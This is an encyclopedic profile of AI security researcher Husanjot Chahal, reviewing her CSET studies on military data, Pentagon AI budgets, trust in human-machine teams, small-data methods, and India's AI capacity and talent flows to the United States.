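# Husanjot Chahal: career and research on AI competition, India and AI risk

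## Education, South Asian security research and the move to CSET

Husanjot Chahal, who also publishes as Husan Chahal, researches international security and artificial intelligence (AI). Her best-known work comes from her years as a research analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University in Washington, D.C. There she studied whether China or the United States has better data for military AI, how trust affects teams of soldiers and machines, and India's capacity to build AI. She later worked in research at OpenAI, then joined the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (ORCG), an organisation that works on global catastrophic risks, mainly in Spanish-speaking countries. ORCG's *Husanjot Chahal* profile describes her as an AI risk analyst. The National Bureau of Asian Research, a US think tank, also named her a nonresident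 fellow, according to New India Abroad's *NBR names two Indian-origin Nonresident Fellows*.

### Delhi, Nottingham and Washington

Chahal earned a bachelor's degree in political science at Lady Shri Ram College, part of the University of Delhi, and a master's in international security and terrorism at the University of Nottingham in England. She later earned a second master's, in security studies, at Georgetown. Before Georgetown, she worked on South Asian security at two research institutes in New Delhi, which her CSET biography names as the Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses, part of the Indian Ministry of Defence, and the Institute of Peace and Conflict Studies. A business directory entry, The Org's *Husan Chahal*, adds that she began her career as a researcher at the first and coordinated programmes at the second.

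At Georgetown, Chahal continued to focus on South Asia. She worked as a research assistant to Professor Jocelyne Cesari at the Berkley Center for Religion, Peace, and World Affairs, where she examined religion and politics in India, according to the center's profile of her. According to The Org, she also supported the research of C. Christine Fair, a Georgetown professor of security studies who wrote *Fighting to the End*, a book about the Pakistan Army. Georgetown's Walsh School of Foreign Service made Chahal its Junior Centennial Fellow, and she won the university's Director's Citizenship Award in 2018 and its Global Citizen Award in 2019.

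Her two jobs outside research were in corporate risk. She worked at Prevalent, a Washington firm that manages cybersecurity risk, where The Org gives her title as business risk intelligence analyst. She also worked in the World Bank's corporate security division, for a short time in late 2018 according to The Org's dates. Nothing in this background involves AI. The closest is a Georgetown certificate in data science, which only The Org mentions.

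### Modi's foreign policy, 2018

Chahal's early writing includes *Modi 4.0: Foreign Policy Hits and Misses*, published in May 2018 in South Asian Voices, an online magazine on South Asian politics and security. The article assesses Prime Minister Narendra Modi's first four years in office and is part of the magazine's *Indian elections 2019* coverage. The magazine's *Husanjot Chahal* page lists it in both English and Hindi.

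Modi had invited the leaders of neighbouring countries to his swearing-in in 2014 and promised a policy of "neighbourhood first". Chahal grouped his government's foreign policy results by distance, from the immediate neighbours through the rest of Asia to the great powers. She concluded that, despite this promise, the government had done worst with its immediate neighbours and better with countries farther away, with its best results in the most distant group.

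She judged India's standing with its immediate neighbours largely by China's. She credited Modi with moving relations with Sri Lanka away from the politics of the island's Tamil minority, but thought India had done little to reduce the Chinese presence there, even with a supposedly friendly government in Colombo from 2015. In the Maldives, President Abdulla Yameen depended increasingly on Chinese money, and India had almost no effective response. She considered Nepal and Pakistan the two biggest failures. India had helped Nepal after the 2015 earthquake, but Nepal's new constitution then caused a rift between the two governments, and a blockade during protests by the Madhesi people of the southern plains made it worse. She thought relations with Pakistan were perhaps at their worst since the 2008 Mumbai attacks, partly because of India's "surgical strikes" and Modi's mention of Balochistan,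 a restive Pakistani province, in his 2016 Independence Day speech.

She saw no change from the previous government in India's policy on Bangladesh. In her view, both governments had relied too much on the leaders of a single party, the Awami League, and had avoided the dispute over the Teesta river. Later events support her criticism. The Hoover Institution's annual survey of India (2026) lists among the country's troubles the collapse of a friendly government in Bangladesh, which brought to power people sceptical of close ties with New Delhi.

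Further afield, Chahal considered Japan the clear success, with progress on infrastructure and nuclear energy and an easy rapport between Modi and Prime Minister Shinzo Abe. Southeast Asia was a partial success. Modi had put new energy into an old policy of looking east, but trade and transport links lagged. She found India's China policy confused. Indian and Chinese troops had faced each other in the Doklam standoff, and India had skipped a forum on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme, because one of its corridors runs through Pakistan. India had also joined talks on four-way cooperation with the United States, Japan and Australia. Then Modi met President Xi Jinping in Wuhan to reset the relationship, and the Indian government told officials to stay away from events marking sixty years of Tibetan exile. Chahal thought this uncertainty could hurt India in the long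 run.

Chahal counted the partnership with the United States among the Modi government's biggest achievements, especially in defence and the agreements that let the two militaries share logistics. She thought it had also strained relations with Russia, which had drawn closer to China and Pakistan. She expected Modi's alliance to win again in 2019 and keep courting the great powers, but left open whether it would improve relations with India's neighbours. The alliance did win in 2019, and Modi's party won a third consecutive mandate in 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

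The article rests on Chahal's judgement rather than on data. She offered no measure of influence in a neighbouring capital and no figure for the Southeast Asian trade that she called "far from vibrant". A reader therefore cannot tell how much influence India lost, or how much of it any Indian government could have kept. Her work at CSET relied far more on quantitative data, but she returned to some of the same subjects. The four-way talks grew into the Quad, the diplomatic forum of the United States, India, Japan and Australia, and she later co-wrote a CSET report on AI in its member countries. South Asian Voices also published a later piece of hers on military AI collaboration between India and the United States.

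### What CSET is

CSET opened in early 2019 inside Georgetown's Walsh School, where Chahal had held her fellowship. Georgetown announced the centre on 28 February, the same day that its main funder, Open Philanthropy, published *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank* (Muehlhauser 2019). Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, gave $55 million over five years. In Georgetown University's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown*, founding director Jason Matheny, who had run the US intelligence services' research agency, argued that demand for policy analysis of AI had grown much faster than the supply. He said that technologists do not always consider the details of policy, nor policymakers those of technology.

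Open Philanthropy, the funder, described a more specific worry on its grant page, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. The worry came from *Technology Roulette*, a report by Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy. Danzig argued that national security officials often care too much about technological superiority. He said this is not the same as security, because it does nothing to prevent accidents or "emergent effects", which arise in a whole system and can't be found in any one of its parts. His example was the First World War. Open Philanthropy thought that some of the most important risks from advanced AI, including arms races, were of these kinds. It thought that a single-minded pursuit of superiority could make them much worse, and that better-advised officials might avoid that.

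This reasoning is in some tension with much of what CSET later published. Studies of who leads in AI patents or has the advantage in data are as useful to officials who want to win arms races as to those who worry about them. CSET also worked directly on accidents, including in a series of papers that explain AI safety to non-specialists. But when it listed Chahal's own subjects in January 2022, "data competitiveness" came first, followed by cooperation and conflict over AI and then AI's military applications.

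Open Philanthropy acknowledged that the grant carried risks. AI might be too poorly understood for the centre to give useful advice yet, and drawing attention to the technology might lead to premature regulation. The funder also said it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left. He did leave, but Open Philanthropy made two more grants in 2021, of $8 million and $38.9 million, bringing the total to about $102 million. By the time CSET announced that it had passed the $100 million mark, its director was Dewey Murdick, who had been its first head of data science.

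Chahal's start date is less certain. The only dates come from The Org, a directory that lists her at CSET from March 2019 to February 2023. If that is right, she joined within weeks of the centre's launch. The timing fits what is known of her studies and her World Bank job. But The Org also lists her as a current OpenAI employee, while ORCG lists that job as past, so the directory is out of date on at least one point.

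Research analysts at CSET write for policymakers. They produce long reports, short "data briefs" that present the findings from a dataset, op-eds and blog posts. Much of their raw material comes from datasets that CSET assembles on research papers, patents and investment. Chahal's brief on India drew on several of them. Anyone can use CAT, an online tool, to compare countries on this data. CSET's founding goals also included providing "practical policy options", so its papers tend to end with recommendations to the US government.

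### Colleagues, and the three inputs to AI

Chahal's main co-authors were four colleagues. One of them, Helen Toner, was CSET's first Director of Strategy and Plans. Before joining CSET, she worked at Open Philanthropy and then studied Chinese AI in Beijing. She succeeded Murdick as interim executive director in September 2025 (CSET, *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director*), and CSET's *Helen Toner* page now lists her as Executive Director.

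Ryan Fedasiuk, a research analyst like Chahal, worked on military AI and China's efforts to acquire foreign technology. He was at the US State Department from 2022 to 2024, and the Federalist Society's *Ryan Fedasiuk* page lists him as a current fellow of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. Carrick Flynn, a research fellow, covered technology law and AI policy. He had earlier helped set up the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford, and CSET's *Carrick Flynn* page lists him as an alumnus. Margarita Konaev, also a research fellow, studied military AI and Russian military innovation. She became Deputy Director of Analysis before she left, and the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, lists her as an adjunct senior fellow on its *Margarita "Rita" Konaev* page.

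Much of what these people wrote concerns talent, data or compute, because building AI systems depends on them. Most AI systems learn from examples. Engineers give a program a very large number of adjustable values, feed it data, and have computers adjust the values gradually until the program's outputs fit the examples. This takes people who know how to do it (talent), examples (data), and the computing power to train and run the system (compute). Outsiders can rarely inspect another country's AI systems, especially military ones, but the inputs are easier to observe. Governments also already have ways to act on these inputs, such as visas for talent, sharing and privacy rules for data, and export controls on the chips that supply compute.

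Talent was an early interest at CSET. Tina Huang of CSET argued that the United States had long relied on people from abroad for its technological lead, and that its competitors knew this. Her colleagues Catherine Aiken and Remco Zwetsloot studied what new AI PhDs want from a job. Counting talent across whole countries is harder than surveying it, because no census records who can build AI systems. Researchers usually use a proxy, such as the number of computer science or engineering graduates, which includes many people who will never work on AI.

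Compute is more tangible because it depends on chips that have to be made and shipped. Fedasiuk's report *Silicon Twist* was about the Chinese military's access to US-made AI chips. In an interview about the report, which CSET summarised, he discussed how Washington could limit that access. Flynn's field included multilateral controls on semiconductor manufacturing.

Of the inputs to AI, data is especially hard to compare across countries. It costs almost nothing to copy, armed forces keep much of theirs secret, and its volume is a poor measure of its worth. A navy that wants to detect submarines can do more with a small set of well-labelled sonar recordings than with a billion shopping receipts. Chahal took up this problem with Fedasiuk and Flynn in 2020.

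## Studies of data and military AI, 2020 to 2021

### Data advantage

In CSET's *Messier than Oil*, published in July 2020, Chahal, Fedasiuk and Flynn asked whether China's 1.4 billion people, extensive surveillance and access to private companies' data would help it build military AI faster than the United States. Many commentators have called data the new oil, and Kai-Fu Lee, who wrote *AI Superpowers*, added that this made China the new Saudi Arabia. Chahal and her coauthors defined a data advantage as access to more data in a way that helps a country develop military AI systems, so a country could have far more data than its rival without having an advantage.

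Training a system on examples of one task may do little to prepare it for another. The Batch, DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, illustrated this in *The Geopolitics of Data*, its summary of the brief, with a self-driving tank that has to cross shelled ground. A country might have a billion kilometres of footage from civilian cars, labelled with lanes, traffic lights and pedestrians. A model trained on it would learn to stay in lane and stop at a red light, but the tank's system has to predict whether the tank can climb out of a crater and whether the mud will bear its weight. The footage contains few craters, and nobody has marked which ones a tank could cross. Another billion kilometres would only make the model better at driving in traffic. A rival with a few thousand kilometres of footage from tanks on a firing range, labelled for passable ground, would be closer to a working system.

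Chahal and her co-authors therefore compared how far countries had got in preparing data for each application. Their threshold was the "experimentation phase", which a country reaches when it has stored the data for an application digitally, cleaned and transformed it, labelled it, and optimised it for training a model. The first country to reach this phase can move faster towards a working system.

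This is a much better measure than total volume, but military secrecy makes it much harder to observe. Elsa Kania of the Center for a New American Security wrote in 2017 that a comprehensive dataset is hard to obtain even on one's own military, according to Defense One's *Don't Neglect 'Small-Data' AI* (2023). The Pentagon's data sits in separate, ageing systems and needs a lot of cleaning before anyone can train a model on it.

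Chahal and her co-authors concluded that China's access to commercial data was unlikely to give it an advantage in military operations. They saw little scope for transferring commercial data, or models trained on it, to military uses. The Batch understood the brief to mean that neither country was clearly ahead, and noted that the Chinese government had emphasised big data since 2014, while the US government had started on its AI strategy only in 2019. The brief's point about specialised data has held up well. Taddeo, Kot and Burling Nebe argue that defence ministries can and should develop AI using battlefield data, which no amount of consumer data could replace. Chahal left data out when she measured India's AI capacity in 2021.

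### What the US military was funding

Military budgets are easier to study than military data, because the Pentagon has to justify its spending to Congress, much of it in public. In *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*, Konaev, Chahal and colleagues (2020) tried to work out how much the US military was spending on AI research, and on what. They used the fiscal year 2020 research budget justification books from the Army, Navy, Marines, Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. The study covered basic, applied and advanced research, which together make up the Pentagon's science and technology programme.

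The books divide this research into 143 large "program elements" containing 674 projects, which contain 2,312 smaller items that the authors called components. The authors searched every description for autonomy keywords, such as "unmanned", "swarm" and "robot", and AI keywords, such as "machine learning", "neural network" and "computer vision". The search linked 789 components (34%) to autonomy and 287 (12%) to AI.

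Spending on this research was harder to estimate. Adding up the AI components misses some spending, because costs aren't broken down by component for every project. Adding up the program elements linked to AI includes a lot of unrelated research and misses AI projects in other programs. The authors calculated both totals, as well as a maximum that adds the AI projects and components in other programs to the total for AI program elements. The table gives their rounded estimates for AI over fiscal years 2018 to 2020, in billions of dollars.

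| | By component | By program element | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 1.2 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| Navy | 2.5 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| Air Force | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| DARPA | 1.6 | 3.1 | 4.2 |
| Total | 5.9 | 5.9 | 11.6 |

The first two totals match after rounding, but only by coincidence. Counting by program element doubles DARPA's figure and cuts the Navy's by over 40%. The paper advised readers to treat the numbers as a sign of priorities rather than a financial account.

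Program elements can be a misleading measure of AI spending, especially in basic research. Three of them held about 80% of the money for basic AI research. One was the Air Force's University Research Initiatives, worth $1.15 billion over seven years. Its description listed AI among many other subjects, but none of its six components contained an AI keyword. DARPA's equivalent program was worth $2.9 billion, and only 19 of its 50 components had a link to AI. The authors concluded that the military was spending much less on basic AI research than its budget suggested, and they worried about where later breakthroughs would come from.

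They found that 198 of the 287 AI components, or 69%, also concerned autonomy. From this they inferred that other AI research, such as AI for cyber defence, got a relatively small share of the money. But the real overlap is probably smaller than 69%, because some of the measured overlap came from the keyword lists. "Autonomous vehicle" was on the AI list and "autonomous" was on the autonomy list, so a description with the first phrase counted towards both. The autonomy list also included "algorithm", a word that could appear in a description of almost any AI research.

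The research itself fell into four broad areas, which the authors illustrated with examples rather than totals:

- **Unmanned systems:** the Army was developing software for combat vehicles that could manoeuvre on their own alongside soldiers.
- **Information processing:** the Air Force was combining data from many sensors to recognise targets and assess damage.
- **Decision support:** a Navy prototype was meant to gather intelligence and work out the best response.
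- **Targeting:** DARPA and the Army were both working on automatic target recognition.

In all four areas, the military wanted people and machines to work together. The study found little sign of the fully autonomous war often imagined in public debate.

They did see a gap in safety research. After reading the descriptions closely, they judged that most of the hundreds of programmes did not mention features such as robustness or reliability, although DARPA had several projects on them. They gave no count, because no keyword search could pick out this research cleanly. This part of the study is closest to the worry about accidents that motivated CSET's founding grant. They recommended that the Pentagon state clearly what it spends on AI, on autonomy and on basic AI research, and that it work with universities and national laboratories to find military uses for AI outside autonomy.

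Later evidence supports their view that AI would mostly assist soldiers. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, the systems in use today are mostly narrow applications that help people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics. Chahal later proposed logistics as a field for joint work with India. These systems have greatly increased the speed and scale of US airstrikes in Iran, but drones still depend heavily on their pilots. Unmanned vehicles also remain a priority. Defense One's *Defense Department budget request goes hard on AI, autonomy* (2025) lists undersea drones, drone swarms, uncrewed "wingmen" for military aircraft and basic AI research among the big requests.

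The second part of the 2020 study, *A Strategic Assessment*, considered how this research might affect deterrence, military effectiveness and cooperation with allies. CSET warned in its summary that the United States might lose much of the benefit if it did not understand when soldiers trust machines.

### Trust in human-machine teams

In human-machine teaming, people share a task with a robot, a virtual assistant or decision software. The Pentagon wanted such machines to become "trusted partners to human operators", in the words of one DARPA budget description. In *Trusted Partners*, Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021) examined what that would take. They defined trust as a person's confidence that a system's conclusions are reliable and that it can do its assigned tasks. The aim is calibration, which means trusting a machine no more and no less than its abilities in a given situation justify.

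When people trust a capable machine too little, they ignore it or leave it unused. The paper called this a trust gap. People often start with high expectations of a new system, then judge it too harshly when it makes a mistake. For example, DARPA's Squad X programme gave infantry squads drones, ground robots and AI that picked out useful information from what the machines gathered, but a squad gains nothing from that information if it doesn't trust it.

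Too much trust leads to automation bias, in which people miss a problem because the machine did not warn them, or follow a machine's advice when it is wrong. Konaev and her co-authors described an experiment with 25 pilots in a flight simulator. When an automated alert indicated an engine fire, all 25 shut the engine down, although every other indicator was normal. They also missed 55% of the errors that the automation did not flag, such as a wrongly loaded altitude. The more experienced pilots were less likely to notice the failures.

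The report's main example of misplaced trust is an incident on 2 April 2003, when a Patriot missile defence system misidentified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The jet was one of two returning from a mission over Baghdad. A tactical director ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired seconds later and killed the pilot. Investigators partly blamed "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation".

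In the paper, the case shows how several sources of trust can combine, and that better software would have addressed only part of the problem. The operators were young and junior, and the Army's air defence culture encouraged faith in the system. Their training had given them little practice in telling friendly aircraft from missiles. They were also under great stress, because Iraq had threatened chemical attacks on the advancing troops.

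Most military research nevertheless focused on the machine, trying to make AI more reliable or better at explaining itself. The authors thought this necessary but insufficient. One set of experiments, with a simulated robotic mule that accompanied soldiers, suggested that reliability may matter more than explanation. Participants' trust fell when the mule made errors, and information about its reasoning did not restore it. Machines that keep learning in the field pose another problem, because their behaviour may change after a soldier has learned to trust it. The authors admitted that most of the evidence came from older automation, which follows fixed rules, and that nobody knew how well those findings applied to machine learning.

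They used the budget data again to show how little the Pentagon studied trust itself. The word "trust" appeared in only 18 of the 789 autonomy components (about 2%) and 11 of the 287 AI components (about 4%). Konaev and Chahal repeated these figures in a CSET commentary, *Building Trust in Human-Machine Teams*, and explained them by saying that technology had moved faster than research on how people work with it, and that trust is hard to define and even harder to measure.

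The figures are weaker evidence than they look. A short budget description can leave out the word even when the research deals with the subject, and the report notes in a footnote that many descriptions used related terms such as "reliability" and "explainability". The broad keyword search also inflated the totals of 789 and 287. Still, Brookings' *Trust but verify* points to the same gap, calling it puzzling that scholars had not systematically studied what shapes US troops' trust in AI.

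Konaev and colleagues recommended research with soldiers in realistic conditions, since most studies took place in laboratories. They also proposed joint research with allies, because attitudes differ between countries. In one survey of 18,000 adults, 70% of respondents in China said they trusted AI, compared with 25% in the United States. Allies that trust the same system to different degrees might find it hard to fight together.

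### Small data approaches

*Messier than Oil* had ended with the possibility that new techniques would make large real-world datasets less important. Chahal, Helen Toner and CSET data scientist Ilya Rahkovsky took this up in *Small Data's Big AI Potential* in September 2021. They set out to explain methods that need little labelled data, partly to show that China's supposed advantage was smaller than people assumed, and grouped these methods into five loose, overlapping categories.

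**Transfer learning** trains a model on a task with plenty of data, then adjusts it for a related task with little. Someone with only a few photos of each rare bird can start with a model already trained to distinguish sparrows from swallows. **Data labelling** methods use large amounts of unlabelled data. Some generate labels automatically, and others select the most useful examples for a person to label. In one study of skin cancer, a model trained on 100 labelled photos selected the next 100 for labelling. **Artificial data generation** creates new examples, for instance by rotating existing images or rendering objects from design software. How well it works depends on how accurate its assumptions about the real data are.

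**Bayesian methods** begin with what experts already know about a problem, expressed mathematically, and update it as data comes in. They also estimate how uncertain each prediction is, which shows what data to collect next. Researchers have used them to monitor earthquakes and possible nuclear tests. In **reinforcement learning**, a system learns by trial and error, for example by playing a video game to raise its score. It often needs enormous amounts of data but produces this data itself during training, frequently in a simulation.

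To compare countries, the authors used CSET's collection of research papers, which covers over 90% of the world's scholarly output and groups papers that cite one another into clusters. They selected clusters in which at least 10% of the papers used a phrase such as "few-shot learning" or "synthetic data". Then they removed 91 irrelevant clusters by hand, including some on "active learning" as a teaching method. That left 150 clusters with 80,324 papers from 2010 to 2020.

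| Approach | Clusters | Papers | Country with most papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer learning | 9 | 8,102 | China |
| Data labelling | 16 | 11,405 | China |
| Artificial data generation | 4 | 1,433 | United States |
| Bayesian methods | 78 | 32,247 | United States |
| Reinforcement learning | 43 | 27,137 | United States |

The United States ranked first in all five categories by citations, adjusted for the papers' age. China came second in four and seventh in Bayesian methods. But Bayesian methods and reinforcement learning accounted for almost three-quarters of the papers, and they fit the "small data" label least well. The authors acknowledged that some of the Bayesian research probably used large datasets. The figures are therefore better evidence about each category than about which country led in small data as a whole.

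Transfer learning had grown most consistently over the decade, and it was the only category that the authors expected to outgrow AI research overall. Their forecast ranked about 55,000 clusters by their probability of growing more than 8% a year between 2020 and 2023, and transfer learning clusters had an average rank of 3,761. The ranking measures the likelihood of fast growth, not its speed. Chahal and Toner blurred this distinction in their Scientific American article *'Small Data' Are Also Crucial for Machine Learning*, where they wrote that transfer learning's growth rate would be much higher than that of AI research as a whole.

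The forecast also suggested that China would extend its lead in transfer learning papers. It was based on the research clusters in which each country's researchers already published, so it assumed that Chinese output would grow along with those clusters. The paper tentatively recommended that the US government fund more transfer learning research. It found that the government funded a smaller share of small data research than of AI research in general, though funding information was available for only 20% to 30% of the publications studied.

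All these figures describe research up to 2020, and the forecast period ended in 2023. Chahal and her co-authors warned that policymakers would go astray if they thought cutting-edge AI would always need large volumes of data. That argument has held up only in part, because the most capable models since then have come from training on more data than ever. Goldman and Grossman (2026) describe powerful models "built on ever larger data sets" as becoming ubiquitous.

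Yet developers adapt these models to new tasks much as Chahal and Toner described. They train a model once on a huge general dataset, then fine-tune it on a small specialised one. Often they skip the fine-tuning and give the model only instructions and a few examples. Even GPT-3, which Chahal and Toner cited in 2021 as a product of big data, could learn some tasks from a handful of examples. Transfer learning succeeded by relying on big data. In their best example, researchers in Bangalore trained a model to find kidneys in ultrasound images with only 45 examples, but they started with a model already trained on ImageNet, a collection of millions of labelled photographs.

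The 2021 brief suggested that small data approaches could narrow the gap between large and small organisations, but that limited computing power and expertise could still hold the small ones back. A hospital or a small navy can now adapt a model with very little data of its own, but only if somebody else has paid to train it. The 2020 brief's distinction between commercial and military data is also less sharp now. A self-driving tank still needs footage of craters, but software that summarises intelligence reports can start from a model trained on public text. Goldman and Grossman argue that military advantage comes from the whole process of collecting and processing data, building models and deploying them. Their view is close to the test Chahal, Fedasiuk and Flynn proposed in 2020, but it covers the use of the finished system as well as the preparation of data.

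## India's AI capacity, talent flows and cooperation with the United States, 2021 to 2023

The Indian government hoped to make the country one of the leaders in AI when it published its national AI strategy in 2018. Chahal, Abdulla and colleagues tried to assess how realistic that was in *Mapping India's AI Potential* (2021), a CSET data brief. It is Chahal's main study of India, and she draws on it in much of her later writing on cooperation with the United States.

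### Five measures and their limits

The authors chose five things that matter to AI development and found a proxy for each.

| Measure | Proxy | Result for India | What the proxy misses or blurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talent | Engineering and computer science graduates | 31 master's graduates per doctorate | Countries classify degrees differently |
| Research | AI papers with an author in India, 2010–19 | 84,384 papers, fourth in the world | Unpublished work, some work not in English, quality |
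| Patents | AI inventions first filed in India, 2002–19 | Eighth in the world | Inventions that firms keep secret |
| Companies and investment | Equity investment in private AI companies, 2015–19 | 361 companies | Public companies, and AI spending inside other firms |
| Compute | Spending on cloud computing | $2.5 billion in 2018 | Firms' own data centres, and how much of the spending is for AI |

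The authors acknowledged that even together these measures are an imperfect gauge of progress in AI. They had the least confidence in the compute figures, which came from industry reports with little explanation of their methods. Following *Messier than Oil*, they did not include data as a measure, because a broad proxy such as population or the amount of online activity could mislead.

All five measures describe India as a whole. IISc (2026), a policy brief from the Indian Institute of Science, has since mapped AI activity by state, city and institution.

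### Talent and research

India produced 894,437 bachelor's graduates in engineering in 2016–17, almost seven times as many as the United States. It produced almost twice as many master's graduates in the field, but less than a third as many doctoral graduates. India had 31 master's graduates for each engineering doctorate, while the United States had nearly 6. Chahal and colleagues attributed India's low share of doctorates to a shortage of research departments, qualified teachers and funding. Only 2.5% of India's higher education institutions ran doctoral programmes.

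They also wrote that most Indian doctoral students go overseas, but their figures for engineering don't support this. India awarded an average of 3,686 engineering doctorates a year from 2015 to 2017, while Indian students earned another 783 a year in the United States. Other countries would have had to award Indian students about 2,900 a year for the total abroad to match the total in India. India's own total rose from 2,785 in 2015 to 4,907 in 2017.

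India ranked fourth by number of AI papers, behind China, the United States and the United Kingdom. About 13,500 of its 84,384 papers (16%) had a foreign co-author, the lowest share among the ten largest producers. Of these, 5,339, or about 40%, had an author in the United States. Indian researchers wrote about five times as many papers with US researchers as with those from any other country. By comparison, US researchers wrote 38,502 AI papers with colleagues in China, and India was only their eighth-largest partner.

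India fell to 15th place when countries were ranked by citations. The paper calls this unsurprising, because international collaboration tends to make research better and more widely cited. But there are two reasons to doubt the ranking. An endnote credits Indian AI papers with 18.2 million citations, which is implausibly high at over 200 per paper. And a year later, Chahal and other CSET researchers placed India in the top ten by citations as well as by papers. The finding that India has a low rate of foreign co-authorship is more reliable than its low citation rank.

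India specialised in speech recognition, which made up 5% of its AI papers, compared with 2% worldwide, perhaps because the country has so many languages. The growth rates for each field are labelled as yearly averages, but the formula in an endnote gives growth over the whole decade. India's output of machine learning papers therefore rose by 124% in total between 2010 and 2019.

### Patents and investment

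India had no AI patents before 2002, according to CSET's data, but ranked eighth by 2019. Applications grew tenfold between 2012 and 2018. CSET counted patent families, which group all the patents for one invention, and assigned each family to the country where it was first filed, so inventions that Indian laboratories file first in the United States don't count toward India's total. Business uses were more common among Indian AI patents than among those from elsewhere, but only 3% of Indian AI patents concerned transport, the largest category worldwide at 24%.

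The 361 companies were all the private, AI-focused firms that CSET could identify among about 51,000 Indian companies on Crunchbase, a business database. US investors took part in deals worth an estimated $858 million between 2015 and 2019, compared with $159 million for Chinese investors.

Chahal and colleagues described the growth in investment after 2018 in two ways that cannot both be right. They wrote that investment "nearly tripled", but also that it rose by more than 400% from 2018 to 2019, which would be more than a fivefold increase. The chart beside the second claim shows each year's investment relative to 2015. In its endnote, they added only that disclosed investment and the number of deals jumped in a similar way.

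The brief's figure of 400% growth in 2019 probably comes from misreading the 2019 level of investment, which was over 400% of the 2015 level, as growth in a single year. Using earlier CSET figures, Zachary Arnold's *What investment trends reveal about the global AI landscape*, published by Brookings, estimated investment in Indian AI companies at $1,072 million in 2019, up 361% since 2015, which implies about $233 million in 2015. If investment had grown by 400% in 2019 alone, the 2018 figure would have been about $214 million, lower than in 2015, but the brief reports steady growth between those years. "Nearly tripled" is the better description, and even that growth came mostly from a few large acquisitions, such as Reliance Industries' purchase of the chatbot company Haptik for about $100 million.

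### Compute, then and now

Compute was India's weakest area. India made no AI chips and had 3 of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, while China had 215 and the United States 113. Most companies rented computing power from American cloud providers. India's cloud spending of $2.5 billion in 2018 was 2.4% of the US figure. Spending was growing fast, but the 2020 total of $3.16 billion was below even the most conservative industry forecast. Chahal and co-authors recommended a central cloud facility built for AI, which the Indian government was already considering.

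The government has since put much more money into compute, mostly through private suppliers. Its IndiaAI Mission has a budget of ₹10,372 crore (over $1 billion). Fourteen companies have won bids to supply graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train most AI systems, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). The chips come from manufacturers including Nvidia, Intel and AMD, so India still depends on foreign chip designs.

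By August 2026 the mission had approved 237 projects for subsidised computing and granted them 9.3 million GPU hours, the news agency ANI reported in *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). That is enough to run about 1,060 GPUs continuously for a year. By comparison, the US company xAI opened a single data centre with 100,000 GPUs in 2024. The government has also selected 20 proposals for Indian foundation models, which are large general-purpose AI models.

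India's scientific computing capacity has also grown. In 2020 an Indian government paper described the country's facilities as islands of "modest excellence" with a few petaflops each (a petaflop is a million billion calculations per second). By September 2026 a national programme had installed 40 supercomputers with a combined 68 petaflops, according to Prokerala's *India's supercomputing capabilities expanding to support AI, weather forecasting, scientific research* (2026).

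### Talent as cooperation

The brief's main political argument is that the flow of Indian talent to the United States is "more an avenue of cooperation than conflict". Chahal developed it in The Diplomat's *India's Tech Talent Flows* (2021). The argument runs as follows:

1. India trains more engineers than its economy can employ, and its universities offer too few places for doctoral study.
2. Many graduates therefore leave, and the United States is their first choice. It took over 36% of Indian students abroad in 2016.
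3. The United States gains from them. Over 90% of Indian graduate students there intend to stay, and first-generation Indian immigrants made up 11% of the founders of the top 50 American AI start-ups, more than immigrants from any other country.
4. India gains as well, through money sent home, investment, outsourcing contracts and shared knowledge.
5. India could not keep these people at a reasonable cost, because better universities and laboratories would take many years to build.

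In response to concerns about brain drain, Chahal wrote that the Indian government does not see skilled emigration as a loss. China and South Korea seem to, since both have paid to bring skilled emigrants home. She and her co-authors quoted a former ambassador's remark that brain drain is better than a "brain in the drain". India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, had also called US support for Indian talent a "win-win".

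A government can be wrong about its own interests, though, and there is less evidence that India gains than that the United States does. Chahal and colleagues measured stay rates and start-up founders in the United States, but not how much investment or knowledge returned to India. India also has too many engineers with first degrees but too few people with doctorates, a shortage that the researchers warned could limit Indian innovation. The argument that India gains is strongest for students who could not have done a doctorate at home.

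Chahal's proposals relied on both governments to make movement easier. She wanted more employment-based green cards, a US visa for entrepreneurs or emerging technologies, and American university campuses in India. She also wanted India to enforce contracts better so that emigrants would do business there. Vanian (2021), in *Pay attention to India's future of A.I*, quoted her as seeing "more hope than fears" about Indian technologists' access to the United States under President Joe Biden.

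US policy became more restrictive in September 2025, when President Donald Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new petitions for H-1B visas, the main US visa for skilled workers, for workers outside the country. Indians had received 71.7% of approved H-1B visas in the figures that Chahal and her co-authors used. US immigration officials later said that the fee did not apply to people who change to the visa from inside the country, such as graduating students. The exemption covers the route most important to Chahal's argument, but the fee shows how much India's share of the benefit depends on US policy.

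### Military logistics

In *The Path of Least Resistance* (April 2021), Margarita Konaev and Chahal looked for a kind of military AI that the United States could realistically develop with other countries. They listed many obstacles. In one survey across 28 countries, about 61% of adults opposed autonomous weapons. European governments wanted more control over their data and less dependence on American technology companies. Armed forces also stored data in incompatible formats, and contractors owned some of it.

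Their answer was logistics and sustainment, the work of moving, supplying and maintaining forces. A typical use is predictive maintenance, in which a model learns from past repair records which parts are likely to fail. Much of this work happens in depots and offices, where a mistake does less harm than in combat, and militaries can adapt software that airlines and shipping companies already use. Logistics work also avoids the debate over "killer robots". Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea were working on it.

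The strategic case was about war. To defend the Baltic states, NATO would have to move thousands of troops and heavy equipment quickly across railways with different track gauges. In the western Pacific, the United States depends on distant bases that Chinese missiles can reach.

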